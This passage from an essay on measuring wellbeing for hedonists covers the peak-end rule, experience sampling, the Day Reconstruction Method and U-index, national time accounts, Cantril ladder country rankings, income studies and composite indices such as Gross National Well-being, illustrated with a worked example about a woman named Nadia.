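The same thing happened outside the laboratory. Patients at a Toronto hospital rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The examinations averaged 23 minutes but varied widely in length. Patients' later ratings of the procedure correlated at 0.67 with the average of their peak discomfort and their discomfort at the end, but at only 0.03 with duration, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

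In a further trial, doctors left the colonoscope in place for about a minute longer in a randomly chosen half of 682 patients. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than the minutes before it, and those who had it remembered the procedure as less unpleasant. The researchers hoped that better memories would make patients more willing to have further colonoscopies if they needed them. Hedonists could accept the extra minute of discomfort if it prevented a serious illness.

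Kahneman and colleagues describe these results as illustrative because the experiments involved short episodes in which people were passive, and none of the episodes mixed pleasure and pain. Nadia's day ended with its worst two hours, so she might well remember it as a bad day, but the experiments can't show whether the peak-end rule applies to 16 hours of mixed experience. They do show that a remembered rating can improve when the sum gets worse, so memory isn't a safe replacement for the sum.

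### Asking at random moments, and asking about yesterday

The most direct alternative is experience sampling. Participants carry a device that prompts them several times a day to report where they are, what they are doing, who they are with and how strongly they feel each of several emotions. If the prompts come at random moments, the average rating is an estimate of average feeling over the waking day, and multiplying it by the number of waking hours gives an estimate of the total.

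A few prompts can easily miss something important. If Nadia gets six random prompts during her 16 hours, the chance that all of them miss her two-hour toothache is (14/16)⁶, or about 45%. Such misses average out in a large sample, unless people are less likely to answer in certain states. Someone having a violent argument or lying on an operating table probably won't answer a prompt, so experience sampling may miss some of the worst suffering.

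The other difficulty is getting people to take part. In *National Time Accounting* (2009), Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues describe experience sampling as the gold standard for measuring feelings, but say it had proved too expensive and burdensome for large, representative samples. Phones have since made the equipment cheaper, but people still have to interrupt what they are doing.

Kahneman, Krueger and others developed the Day Reconstruction Method as a more practical alternative. It works as follows:

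1. Respondents answer general questions, including one about life satisfaction, before thinking about the day can influence their answers.
2. They write a diary of the previous day, dividing it into episodes.
3. For each episode, they record when it began and ended, what they were doing, where they were and who they were with. They also rate how strongly they felt each of twelve feelings, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much).
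4. Researchers average the ratings, giving longer episodes more weight.

This avoids duration neglect, because the length of an episode is measured in clock time and respondents report only how it felt. The peak-end rule could still distort the rating of a single long episode, such as Nadia's eight hours of work.

The questionnaire takes 45 to 75 minutes, and the researchers paid each respondent $75. They therefore designed a shorter telephone version, the Princeton Affect and Time Survey. Interviewers go through the whole previous day with the respondent, then ask about six feelings in each of three randomly chosen 15-minute intervals from that day. In 2006, Gallup used it to interview 3,982 people in the United States, with a response rate of 37%.

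Krueger and Stone tested how well people remember yesterday's feelings by surveying 168 workers in New York State. The workers answered six prompts a day for three days, and were interviewed by telephone about the same days afterwards. For moments covered by both the prompts and the interviews, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.41 for happiness and 0.54 for pain. When the researchers averaged each person's answers, the correlations rose to 0.75 and 0.86. Recall seems good enough for comparing people, but much less useful for establishing how someone felt at a particular moment.

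Asking about a particular day also gives different results from asking about life in general. When Krueger and colleagues asked 252 women in Texas how much they liked various activities, child care came second out of thirteen. It came ninth when a different group of Texan women rated their enjoyment of episodes from the day before. Some of the difference may come from the samples, but a mother who is asked whether she likes looking after her children is probably not thinking mainly about what happened yesterday.

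### Net affect and the U-index

Respondents rate several feelings, so researchers need a way to combine them. The telephone survey's designers calculated net affect as the rating for happiness minus the average of the ratings for stress, sadness and pain. The U-index, where U stands for "unpleasant" or "undesirable", is the share of time in which the strongest feeling is a negative one. Here are some ratings that Nadia might have given for her day:

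| Episode | Hours | Happy | Stressed | Sad | In pain | Net affect | Unpleasant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for her father | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Working | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | +3 | No |
| Evening with friends | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +4 | No |
| Toothache | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | −4 | Yes |

Her time-weighted net affect is (0 + 24 + 16 − 8) / 16 = +2, and her U-index is 4/16, or 25%. The two hours with her father count as neutral in net affect but unpleasant in the U-index, because her three negative feelings averaged only 2 although her stress was 4.

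In this example, net affect equals the instant utility in the earlier table, but the two may not match in real ratings. Researchers have to decide how to weigh the feelings against each other. If we subtract the strongest negative feeling instead of the average negative feeling, the four episodes score −2, +1, +3 and −5, and Nadia's average falls from +2 to about +0.4.

Net affect also puts pleasant and unpleasant feelings on one scale. Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, surveyed more than 4,000 American adults and found that positive and negative feelings formed separate statistical factors, so the negative ratings were not simply the positive ones reversed. This is a reason to publish the positive and negative scores as well as the difference between them, though it doesn't prove that pleasure can't offset pain.

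The U-index avoids most of this arithmetic. For person *i*, let *h*ᵢⱼ be the length of episode *j*, and let *I*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the episode is unpleasant and 0 if it isn't. For a group of *N* people,

U = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (Σⱼ *I*ᵢⱼ*h*ᵢⱼ / Σⱼ *h*ᵢⱼ)

which is the average share of time that its members spend in an unpleasant state. To calculate it, researchers only need to know whether the strongest negative feeling in an episode was stronger than the strongest positive one.

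The U-index therefore works even if the steps on the rating scale are very unequal. Suppose the true strength of a feeling is the square of its rating. Nadia's happiness when she was with her father would really be 4 and her stress 16, which changes her net affect from 0 to −2, but the episode still counts as unpleasant. It also doesn't matter if one person uses the whole scale while another never goes above 4. Because the index measures time, which has equal units and a true zero, a U-index of 20% means twice the share of unpleasant time as a U-index of 10%.

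For the U-index to be accurate, respondents have to use the scale in the same way for good and bad feelings. If someone plays down stress but not happiness, their U-index will be too low. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics asked ten people whether the feeling they had rated highest was really their strongest, and all ten said yes every time. This is encouraging, but the sample was small.

The main weakness of the U-index, from a hedonist's point of view, is that it ignores intensity. An hour of mild irritation counts the same as an hour of agony, so a drug that turned agony into moderate pain might not change the index at all. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare the index to a poverty rate, which doesn't show how poor the poor are. (Estimates of how many hours animals spend in pain usually deal with this by counting different intensities separately.)

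A small change in a rating near the dividing line can also change the U-index a lot. If Nadia had rated her stress at work as 5 instead of 3, her net affect would have fallen only from 2 to about 1.7, but her U-index would have jumped from 25% to 75%. Adding another negative feeling to the list can raise the U-index but never lower it. The official French and American surveys asked about feelings in different ways, and their U-indices depended heavily on which feelings were included.

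### What national time accounts found

Krueger and colleagues wanted governments to publish national time accounts alongside national income. These would record how people spend their time and how they feel while doing so. They demonstrated the idea with the 2006 telephone survey, in which Americans spent 18.6% of their waking time in an unpleasant state. The share was 7.4% during sport and exercise, 9.7% while eating, 18.1% while watching television, 26.9% at work and 33.8% while caring for another adult. It was lowest on Sundays, at 13.7%, and highest on Mondays, at 21.7%.

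Time accounts can also help explain differences between groups. On weekdays, people aged 25 to 64 had a U-index of 20.4%, compared with 16.1% for older people. Krueger and colleagues calculated that 58% of this gap came from differences in what the two groups did, mainly because the younger group worked more.

People with household incomes below $30,000 had a U-index of 22.5%, compared with 15.7% for those above $100,000. The gap arose because poorer people found the same activities less pleasant, not because they spent their time on less pleasant activities. Having more money may make activities more pleasant, or cheerful people may be better at earning it. The gap itself is uncertain, since Kapteyn and colleagues found no consistent relationship between income and several measures of experienced wellbeing.

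Results for unemployed people also vary. In the American survey, they had a higher U-index than people with jobs and were especially sad while looking for work or watching television. In *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being*, Hoang and Knabe (2021) used British diaries from 2014 and 2015 and found no clear difference in how employed and unemployed people felt during the same kinds of activities. Work was one of the least enjoyable parts of the day for employed people, and unemployed people spent more of their time on things they enjoyed.

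The best-known comparison between countries involved 810 women in Columbus, Ohio, and 820 in Rennes, France, in 2005. Among the Americans, 26% were "very satisfied" with their lives, compared with 13% of the French women. But the Americans also spent more of their time in an unpleasant state, 18.8% compared with 16.0%. Between a third and 40% of that gap came from differences in how the two groups spent their time.

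Krueger and colleagues think the two measures gave different results mostly because Americans describe their lives more emphatically. The answers give this some support, since the Americans were also more likely to choose the lowest categories. But the French women may really have had more pleasant days and still been less satisfied with their lives, because the two questions ask about different things. The researchers also could not interview anyone who was away on holiday, so they missed most of the 21 extra vacation days that the French women reported taking.

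The attempt to measure long-term trends was less successful. Older American surveys recorded what people did but not how they felt, so Krueger and colleagues gave each activity its 2006 U-index and applied it to diaries going back to 1965. The estimated share of men's time that was unpleasant fell from 20.9% in 1965–66 to 19.9% in 2005, while women's stayed at 19.4%. This method assumes that watching television or doing the laundry felt the same in 1965 as in 2006. Even within the 2006 survey, the type of activity explained only 6% of the variation in happiness between episodes. The figures therefore reflect changes in how Americans used their time, but are very weak evidence of whether they felt better.

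### Whether governments still collect the data

Tracking feelings properly over time would require governments to ask about them in every round of their time-use surveys. Stone and Krueger, who both worked on the original project, later listed six countries that had included some version of these questions: the United States, France, Poland, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and Canada. The Bureau of Labor Statistics added a wellbeing module to its annual American Time Use Survey in 2010, 2012 and 2013, then stopped, although a National Academy of Sciences panel had strongly recommended continuing.

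The bureau ran the module once more, from March to December 2021, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *ATUS Modules* page. The time diary itself received approval for continued collection in September 2025, according to *Note to Reviewer* (Woods and Denton, 2025), but the extra questions now seem to be about other subjects. In 2025 they covered access to paid and unpaid leave, and FedScoop (2026), a news site about government technology, reported that the bureau planned to ask about people's use of artificial intelligence for two years from January 2027. The United States still has current figures for how people spend their time, but apparently no official figures since 2021 for how they feel while doing it.

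### Are momentary reports more valid?

The case for momentary reports is that people can observe a feeling while they have it but have to reconstruct it later. Some physical evidence also suggests that the ratings reflect more than a habit of choosing high or low numbers. In an experiment that Krueger and colleagues describe, researchers pressed the same hot object against the legs of 17 people while scanning their brains. Those who reported more pain also had more activity in several brain regions.

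Still, the number a person chooses in a momentary report depends on more than the feeling. In the 2006 survey, average happiness was 4.35 out of 6 when interviewers asked about it first and 3.99 when they asked about it last. A person's net affect can also differ a good deal between two ordinary days a few weeks apart. Asking about the present removes errors of memory, but two people who both answer 4 may not feel the same.

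Averages over waking time can also hide changes in the total. Krueger and colleagues point out that if people learned to sleep half as much without feeling any worse, their measures would show no improvement, though a hedonist would count this as a large gain. If Nadia slept four hours instead of eight and still averaged +2 while awake, her daily total would rise from +32 to +40.

Even with these flaws, momentary reports are closer than life satisfaction ratings to what hedonists want to measure. But the Day Reconstruction Method takes about an hour to complete, while a life satisfaction question takes a few seconds.

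## Life satisfaction as a substitute for happiness

When a newspaper names the happiest country in the world, it is usually reporting answers to the Cantril ladder, a life evaluation question that the psychologist Hadley Cantril published in 1965. The polling company Gallup has asked it in almost every country since 2005. If people's answers were a good guide to how they feel, hedonists would already have two decades of data on most of the world's population.

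### From the ladder to the ranking

Interviewers ask people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10. The top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst. People then say which step they feel they are standing on now.

The World Happiness Report, published annually by Oxford University, Gallup and other partners, ranks countries by the answers. Gallup interviews about 1,000 people a year in most countries, by telephone or face to face. Researchers weight the answers to represent each country's population, then average them over three years to get a larger sample.

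*International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) ranks 147 countries by their average scores for 2023 to 2025. Finland comes first at 7.764, followed by Iceland (7.540), Denmark (7.539) and Costa Rica (7.439). The United States is 23rd at 6.816, China 65th at 6.074 and India 116th at 4.536. Afghanistan is last at 1.446, far below the next lowest, Sierra Leone, at 3.251. Scores in the middle are so close together that sampling error alone can move a country many places.

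The published chart divides each country's bar into coloured segments for six factors: GDP per person, social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom, generosity and corruption. Many readers conclude that the score is an index of these six things, but it is only the average answer to the ladder question. Helliwell and colleagues use the factors afterwards, in a statistical model that tries to explain why the averages differ:

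score = 1.16 + Σₖ *b*ₖ(*x*ₖ − *d*ₖ) + residual

Here *x*ₖ is the country's value on factor *k*, *d*ₖ is the worst value of any country on that factor, and *b*ₖ is the estimated change in the ladder score for each one-unit increase in the factor. An imaginary country called Dystopia, which has the worst value on all six factors, would score 1.16.

Suppose 90% of people in a country have someone to count on in trouble, compared with 40% in Dystopia. The estimated coefficient for social support is 2.82, so this factor contributes 2.82 × 0.5 = 1.41 points to the country's bar. The residual is the part of the score that the model leaves unexplained. If statisticians found they had overstated the country's GDP, its GDP segment would shrink and its residual would grow, but its score would stay the same.

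### The reasons for ranking by evaluation

Gallup also asks whether people experienced certain feelings "during a lot of the day yesterday". Helliwell and colleagues measure positive emotion by averaging the yes-or-no answers about laughter, enjoyment and doing or learning something interesting, and negative emotion by averaging those about worry, sadness and anger. They publish rankings for both in an appendix, but base the main ranking on the ladder.

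The World Happiness Report defends calling its life satisfaction ranking a happiness ranking because "happiness" can mean a judgement as well as an emotion. Someone can be happy *about* their life, and philosophers have used the word for a good life since ancient times. Hedonists can accept this point about language, but they want to measure the emotion. The report's website comes close to their view. It defines wellbeing as the quality of a person's life as they experience it, and describes health, wealth and relationships as "good because they help us to feel good", which sounds like a reason to rank countries by how people feel.

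Emotions depend on the events of one day, but unusual days largely cancel out in a national sample of 3,000 people, so the argument that evaluations are more stable has little force there. The argument that evaluations are more complete won't persuade a hedonist, who wants to leave out anything they include besides feeling.

Helliwell and colleagues also point out that evaluations vary more between countries than emotions do, and that national circumstances explain them better. The six-factor model accounts for 76% of the variation in ladder scores, compared with 43% for positive emotions and 35% for negative ones. But this makes evaluations a better substitute for happiness only if feelings depend on those circumstances. If people in rich and poor countries felt much the same from day to day, a good measure of feeling would correlate only weakly with GDP.

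In the model, a country with twice the GDP per person scores about 0.2 points higher on the ladder if the other five factors are equal, but GDP has no detectable relationship with positive emotions. The emotion questions are yes-or-no, which makes them cruder than the eleven-point ladder and may partly explain why the model fits them less well. Still, a closer relationship with GDP would be an odd reason to prefer the ladder.

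The results for negative emotions should worry hedonists more, since suffering is half of what they want to know about. When Helliwell and colleagues add both kinds of emotion to their model of the ladder, a rise of ten percentage points in positive emotions is associated with a ladder score about 0.2 points higher, while negative emotions make no detectable difference. Other factors in the model, such as having nobody to count on, may already account for some of the effect of suffering.

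The website also calls the ladder "democratic and universal", because respondents decide for themselves what matters in life. Researchers who build an index from income, health and education must choose the items and how much each one counts. The website's point is a good argument for using the ladder instead of such an index, but a weaker one for using it instead of questions about feelings. Researchers who ask about feelings must choose which ones to include, but they don't have to decide how much money matters compared with health.

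Helliwell and colleagues argue that governments need an overall measure to settle trade-offs between policies. Hedonists agree, and their overall measure is pleasure minus suffering.

### Countries in a different order

These objections would matter less in practice if the ladder and the questions about yesterday ranked countries in much the same order. The two agree to some extent at the bottom of the rankings, where Afghanistan has the lowest ladder score and the fewest positive emotions, and is among the five countries with the most negative emotions.

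Country rankings by ladder score and by positive emotions agree much less at the top. Eight of the ten countries with the highest ladder scores are Western and industrial, but only one of the top ten for positive emotions is in Western Europe. Six are in Latin America, two in Southeast Asia and one in sub-Saharan Africa.

Gallup's Positive Experience Index is the percentage of yes answers to questions about rest, respect, laughter, learning and enjoyment. Philstar's *Pinoys among those with highest ‘positive experiences’* (2024) gives the highest scores for 2023, and Business Wire's *Latin American Countries Continue to Lead the World in Positive Emotions* gives scores for negative experiences in the same year. The table compares these scores with the 2026 ladder ranking, which covers 2023 to 2025.

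| Country | Positive experiences | Negative experiences | Ladder score | Ladder rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraguay | 86 | 27 | 6.198 | 57 |
| Panama | 86 | 28 | 6.547 | 39 |
| Guatemala | 85 | 34 | 6.533 | 42 |
| Mexico | 84 | 28 | 6.972 | 12 |
| Costa Rica | 83 | 33 | 7.439 | 4 |

Paraguay does slightly better than Costa Rica on both kinds of experience, and fewer of its people reported a lot of stress (35% compared with 45%). Yet Costa Ricans place themselves more than a step higher on the ladder. Indonesia and Mexico both had a positive score of 84, but Indonesia ranks 87th on the ladder. The two rankings are sometimes more similar. The Asunción Times reports that in a later Gallup study, Denmark, which is third on the ladder, had the largest share of people who enjoyed the previous day, just ahead of Paraguay.

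Blanchflower and Bryson (2023), in *Wellbeing Rankings*, combined data on around four million people from 2008 to 2017 to rank 164 countries on life evaluation, three other positive measures and four negative ones. The order also differed markedly between the positive and negative measures. A hedonist therefore can't simply replace the life evaluation ladder with a ranking by enjoyment, because countries where many people enjoy themselves may also have many people in pain.

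### What income does to each measure

People in different countries may understand the questions differently, so comparisons within one country are also useful. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses from a Gallup survey that interviewed 1,000 Americans a day in 2008 and 2009. Respondents answered the ladder question and reported which of several emotions they had felt a lot the day before.

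The correlations between the ladder and the emotions were all below 0.31. These figures understate how closely evaluations follow feelings in general, since feelings on a single day are a poor guide to how someone usually feels. But the ladder and the emotions were also associated with different circumstances. The next table shows how strongly four circumstances were associated with each measure, on a scale where 1 is the difference in that measure between people with higher and lower incomes. Kahneman and Deaton describe the gap in income between these groups as roughly fourfold. Negative numbers mean that people were worse off.

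| Circumstance | Positive emotions | Freedom from worry and sadness | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache yesterday | −4.45 | −3.41 | −0.78 |
| Spent yesterday alone | −7.13 | −2.10 | −0.75 |
| Cares for an elderly or disabled adult | −0.49 | −1.02 | −0.25 |
| College degree | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.48 |

Having a headache was associated with a larger drop in positive emotion than having a low income, but a smaller drop in life ratings on the ladder. This is partly because the headache and the emotions were from the same day. Timing does not explain as easily why graduates rated their lives higher than non-graduates with similar incomes, even though their days were hardly any more pleasant.

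Kahneman and Deaton famously concluded that emotional wellbeing stopped improving at an income of about $75,000 a year. Ladder scores kept rising with income, and were 0.23 points higher among people with household incomes above $120,000 than among those with $90,000 to $120,000, but the richer group did no better on positive emotions, worry or sadness. If this is right, life evaluation is a very poor substitute for feeling among well-off people.

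*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) found no plateau. The study collected 1,725,994 experience-sampling reports from the phones of 33,391 employed American adults, who answered "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Their average feeling rose steadily with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same improvement. The slope was almost identical below and above $80,000. The participants were not a representative sample, but it is hard to see why that would produce such a straight line.

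Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together to resolve the conflict, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed the phone data, comparing less happy and happier people at each income level. Among the least happy 15%, feelings improved with income up to $100,000 but hardly at all beyond it. Among the happiest 30%, feelings improved faster above $100,000 than below it.

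Killingsworth and colleagues also explained why the 2010 study had found a plateau for everyone. A yes-or-no question can't register any improvement once someone has answered yes, and in the top income groups positive emotions already averaged 89% of the maximum score. They compare this to a dementia test, which can measure how severe someone's dementia is but can't rank healthy people by intelligence, because most of them get full marks. In the same way, the 2010 questions measured unhappiness rather than happiness.

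Gallup's international questions about emotions have the same weakness. When over 80% of answers are positive, a country's rank mostly reflects how many people lacked good feelings, not how good everyone else felt. So Paraguay's lead over Costa Rica is not strong evidence that Paraguayans feel more pleasure in total.

Even the plateau among unhappy people is uncertain. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that Killingsworth and colleagues took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it from the new data. When Arslan estimated the shape of the curve from the data, a straight line fitted about as well as a bent one.

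It is no longer safe to say that money stops improving people's feelings above some level of income, but income is still more strongly related to life satisfaction than to feelings. In Killingsworth's data, log income correlated at 0.17 with life satisfaction and 0.09 with average feeling. Random error probably doesn't explain this gap, because the measure of feeling averaged about fifty reports per person while life satisfaction came from a single question.

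Both relationships are weak. Median happiness at household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 differed by only about five points on a 100-point scale. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* describes analyses of American and German data that found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

### What people picture at the top

The wording of the ladder question may help to explain why its answers follow income. Researchers have also used a picture of a ladder to ask people about their position in society, so respondents might take it as a question about status. Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, tested this with 1,581 British adults. Each participant answered one of five versions of the question:

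1. the original Cantril ladder;
2. the same question without the ladder;
3. the same question without the ladder or the words "bottom" and "top";
4. a scale on which 10 was the happiest life for them;
5. a scale on which 10 was the most harmonious life for them.

Participants rated their own lives, then wrote five short descriptions of what each end of the scale meant to them. They also chose the level they would like to be at. The researchers counted how many of the words describing the top of the scale were in standard dictionaries of words for power and money.

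For the original ladder, 17.3% of the words were about power or money. Removing the ladder reduced this share to about 11%, and removing the words "bottom" and "top" as well reduced it to about 7%. The share was about 5% for the harmony scale. Without the ladder, people who mentioned money wrote more about financial security and less about being rich, and health and family came up more often.

People's ratings of their own lives showed a similar pattern. The standardised relationship between these ratings and how high people placed themselves in society was 0.54 for the original ladder, 0.43 for both versions without the ladder and 0.31 for the happiness scale.

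Fewer than a third of those who saw the original ladder wanted to be at the top. On average they preferred 8.39, compared with 8.87 among those who saw the question without the ladder. If 10 meant the best possible life for them, it is strange that so many chose a lower number. Perhaps they pictured a rich and powerful person's life and didn't entirely want it. But most people didn't choose 10 on the other scales either, and Nilsson and colleagues have no clear explanation for that.

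The experiment is good evidence that the ladder makes people think more about wealth and power than other wordings do. It doesn't show that they think mainly about these things, since more than four fifths of the words were about something else. People may also think about different things when they describe the top of a scale than when they choose their own number. All the participants were British, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

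The usual life satisfaction question doesn't use a ladder, so it may avoid some of this effect. But Nilsson and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.75 between answers to the two types of question. They also cite earlier work in which people asked about life satisfaction emphasised wealth more than people asked about harmony. Changing the wording would probably make life evaluations less sensitive to status without turning them into reports of feeling.

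### Satisfied preferences or good experiences

Whether it matters that people think about money depends on what the survey is for. Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, distinguishes using the answers as evidence of how far people's preferences are satisfied from using them as evidence of how good their experiences are. These can differ because people want things besides experiences, such as not being deceived.

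Adler, a legal scholar at Duke University, thinks happiness researchers often confuse happiness with life satisfaction. He quotes the economist Richard Easterlin, who wrote that he used "happiness", "satisfaction", "utility", "welfare" and similar terms interchangeably. Adler asks how a financial economist would react to somebody who treated income, consumption and wealth as the same thing.

Treating life satisfaction as a substitute for happiness can change the results of a policy analysis. Economists sometimes use life satisfaction to put a price on things that nobody sells, such as clean air. Suppose an extra $1,000 of income a year goes with 0.02 more points of life satisfaction, and cleaner air goes with 0.1 more. The cleaner air is then worth $5,000 a year. But if income improves people's feelings only half as much as it raises their life satisfaction, while cleaner air improves both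 equally, it would take $10,000 a year to improve their feelings as much as the cleaner air does, so the estimate based on life satisfaction would be half as large as it should be.

Adler is sceptical of both uses. He thinks life satisfaction is poor evidence of satisfied preferences because people want different things and use the scale differently. He thinks it would be better to ask people directly which outcomes they prefer.

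Adler separates a strong position on experience from a weak one. The strong position, which he attributes to the economist Richard Layard, is that only a person's mental states affect their welfare. On this view, the two businessmen in Kagan's example, one loved and one deceived, are equally well off. The weak position is that experience is one important part of welfare among others. Adler considers this by far the most plausible basis for using the surveys, though he also objects to it. Hedonists must accept the strong position and also hold that the mental states that matter are pleasure and pain.

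The best defence of life satisfaction is that it lets people weigh what matters to them. Nadia's two hours caring for her father added nothing to her hedonic total, but she may think that looking after him is one of the best things in her life and put herself on step 8 partly for that reason. No outside expert is better placed than she is to decide how much caring for him should count compared with her toothache.

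This is a strong argument for asking Nadia about her life, but it isn't a hedonist one. She rates her life higher because she values caring for her father, whether or not it feels good. A desire theorist can say that her life goes better because she is doing what she wants, and an objective list theorist can say that caring for a parent is good for her in itself. For a hedonist, the care improves her life only through feelings, such as pride when she thinks about it. A full record of her feelings would already include that pride, so adding her evaluation would count it twice.

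Desire theorists can't rely entirely on her answer either, since she could be as mistaken about her life as the deceived businessman was. One could avoid this problem by holding that feeling satisfied with one's life is itself part of welfare. Adler describes such a view. It counts only mental states, but it is not hedonism, because it values satisfaction as well as pleasure.

Hedonists can still use life satisfaction as indirect evidence of how people feel. People who feel better tend to rate their lives higher, so the six-point gap between Finland and Afghanistan very probably reflects a difference in feeling too. Smaller gaps are weaker evidence, especially between groups that differ in income or status.

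Comparing policies by ladder scores carries a similar risk. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, caring for an elderly or disabled adult was associated with about the same increase in worry and sadness as having a low income, but with only a quarter of the drop in ladder score. A government that wanted to reduce worry and sadness, but used ladder scores to choose between helping carers and raising incomes, could therefore give carers much too little weight.

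## Gross National Well-being and other composite indices

To build a composite index, its designers list the things they think make life good, measure each one, and use weights to combine the results into a single score. With the ladder, respondents decide for themselves what matters in life.

A hedonist's list of the components of wellbeing would contain only pleasure and suffering. A longer list could still be useful to hedonists if the other items were good evidence of how people feel now or will feel later.

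### Gross National Well-being

The International Institute of Management, a private research and training organisation in the United States, published the Gross National Well-being Index in 2005. The institute's president, Med Jones, explains the index in a white paper, The Economics Journal's *Gross National Happiness / Well-being (GNH / GNW)* (2005). Jones argues that prosperity has left many Americans stressed and depressed, and that governments should track seven dimensions of wellbeing through surveys and statistics.

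| Dimension | Examples of the statistics |
|---|---|
| Mental | Antidepressant use, number of psychotherapy patients |
| Physical | Chronic illness, disability, obesity, unnatural deaths |
| Workplace | Job income, jobless claims, labour lawsuits |
| Social | Education levels, discrimination, divorce, crime |
| Economic | Consumer debt, income distribution, money left for savings |
| Environmental | Pollution, noise, traffic |
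| Political | Local democracy, individual freedom, conflicts |

The survey asks people to rate their satisfaction with each area from 0 (very dissatisfied) to 10 (very satisfied), with 5 as neutral. They then answer four open questions about what makes them happy, what causes them stress, what their government should do to increase their wellbeing, and which public projects affect them most. The open answers may help explain why people are happy or unhappy, but they don't provide amounts to add up.

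The mental dimension is closest to what a hedonist wants to measure, because it covers how often and how strongly people had positive and negative feelings over the past year. But people have to sum up that year from memory, and they misjudge even a 90-second episode. Some of the other questions cover several things at once. The physical question includes illness, danger to life and property, and the cost of healthcare, so a healthy person who worries about medical bills has to decide how much each counts before choosing a number.

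Some of the statistics are also hard to interpret. If antidepressant use goes up, more people may be depressed, or more depressed people may be getting treatment. A rising divorce rate could mean that marriages are getting worse or that it has become easier to leave a bad one.

The white paper describes the index as a function of the average of all these measures, but does not specify the function. It gives no fixed weights and no method for putting lawsuits, antidepressant use and satisfaction ratings on a common scale. It mentions a first global survey in 2005, but gives no sample size or national results. It does cite figures on the United States, such as a rise in major depression from 3.33% of adults in 1991–92 to 7.06% in 2001–02, but these come from other studies. In the white paper, Gross National Well-being is therefore a proposal for measuring how countries are doing, without published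 results. Encyclopedia articles about the index rely heavily on the institute's material, so they are not independent evidence. NPTEL's *Quality of Life*, a set of lecture notes from an Indian online education programme, describes the survey's seven areas.

The name also causes confusion. The white paper offers "Gross National Happiness Index" as an alternative name, in honour of the king of Bhutan, who used the phrase "Gross National Happiness" in 1972. Bhutan later created its own index of that name, with different authors and method. Gallup uses the institute's phrase differently in *Why World Leaders Must Track Gross National Well-Being*, which argues that gross national wellbeing changes before GDP does.

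### How weights can reverse a ranking

Jones would let each country choose its own weights, as long as health and safety generally count for more than anything else. Suppose people in two invented countries, Norland and Sudland, give these average ratings:

| Dimension | Norland | Sudland |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | 8 | 5 |
| Physical | 5 | 8 |
| Workplace | 6 | 6 |
| Social | 8 | 5 |
| Economic | 5 | 7 |
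| Environmental | 7 | 6 |
| Political | 6 | 6 |
| Average with equal weights | 6.43 | 6.14 |

Norland leads if all seven dimensions count equally, and it still leads, by 6.33 to 6.27, if the physical dimension counts one and a half times as much as each of the others. But if the physical dimension counts twice as much, Sudland leads by 6.38 to 6.25. Both unequal weightings follow Jones's rule that health and safety should count most, yet they put different countries first. A hedonist who trusted the mental ratings would think people in Norland felt much better.

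In general, if *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are two countries' scores on item *k*, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that item, the gap between their totals is

Σₖ *w*ₖ(*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ)

When two countries are compared on a composite index and each does better on at least one item, the choice of weights can put either country first. The weights don't affect the order only when one country does at least as well on every item. Interviewing more people would not help, because the uncertainty is about how much each item matters rather than what the ratings are.

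*Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN Secretary-General's appointed High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, compares several ways of choosing weights. One is to base them on statistical patterns in the data, for example by giving more weight to items that tend to rise and fall together. But how items vary doesn't determine how much they matter. Toothache, for example, might be terrible even if it were unrelated to everything else in a survey.

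Equal weights are easy to explain, and they are used in the Human Development Index, a UN index of health, education and income. The expert group calls them essentially arbitrary. They also depend on how the designers divide up their list, since splitting "health" into "physical health" and "mental health" doubles its weight relative to the other items. Asking experts or the public to choose the weights makes the value judgements more open, but the answers depend on who takes part and how the questions are worded.

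Researchers can also take the weights from people's preferences, or estimate them from life satisfaction data. If doubling someone's income goes with 0.2 more points of life satisfaction and good health goes with 0.6 more, good health gets three times the weight of doubled income. Estimating the weights this way is less arbitrary, but it turns the index into a prediction of life satisfaction. In a country that already asks about life satisfaction, the answers are more informative than the index because they also reflect whatever it leaves out.

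Hedonists could estimate weights in the same way from data on feelings. These weights would probably be quite different, since Kahneman and Deaton found that headaches were more strongly associated than income with positive emotions, but less strongly with the ladder. An index that used them might be helpful in places where nobody has surveyed feelings, provided that weights estimated elsewhere also applied there.

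### Indonesia first, or Finland

Some composite scores consist entirely of people's ratings of their own lives. The Global Flourishing Study, led by researchers at Harvard and Baylor universities, has surveyed more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and territories. Its questions cover happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character, relationships and financial security. In the first results, from 2025, Indonesia had the highest average score and Japan the lowest.

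Indonesia is only 87th on the ladder. Finland, which is first, did not take part in the flourishing study, so the two rankings differ on Indonesia's position but do not directly conflict on whether Indonesians are better off than Finns.

Indonesia also came first when people were simply asked how happy they were. Aaj TV's *World’s happiest country* (2026) reports on an Ipsos poll that put this question to 23,268 adults in 29 countries. In Indonesia, 85% said "very happy" or "rather happy", compared with an average of 74% across all the countries. The Netherlands came second with 84%, and it is also seventh on the ladder. Indonesia's lead in the flourishing study may therefore have less to do with combining many items, such as meaning and relationships, than with the difference between asking people whether they are happy and asking them to place their lives on a ladder.

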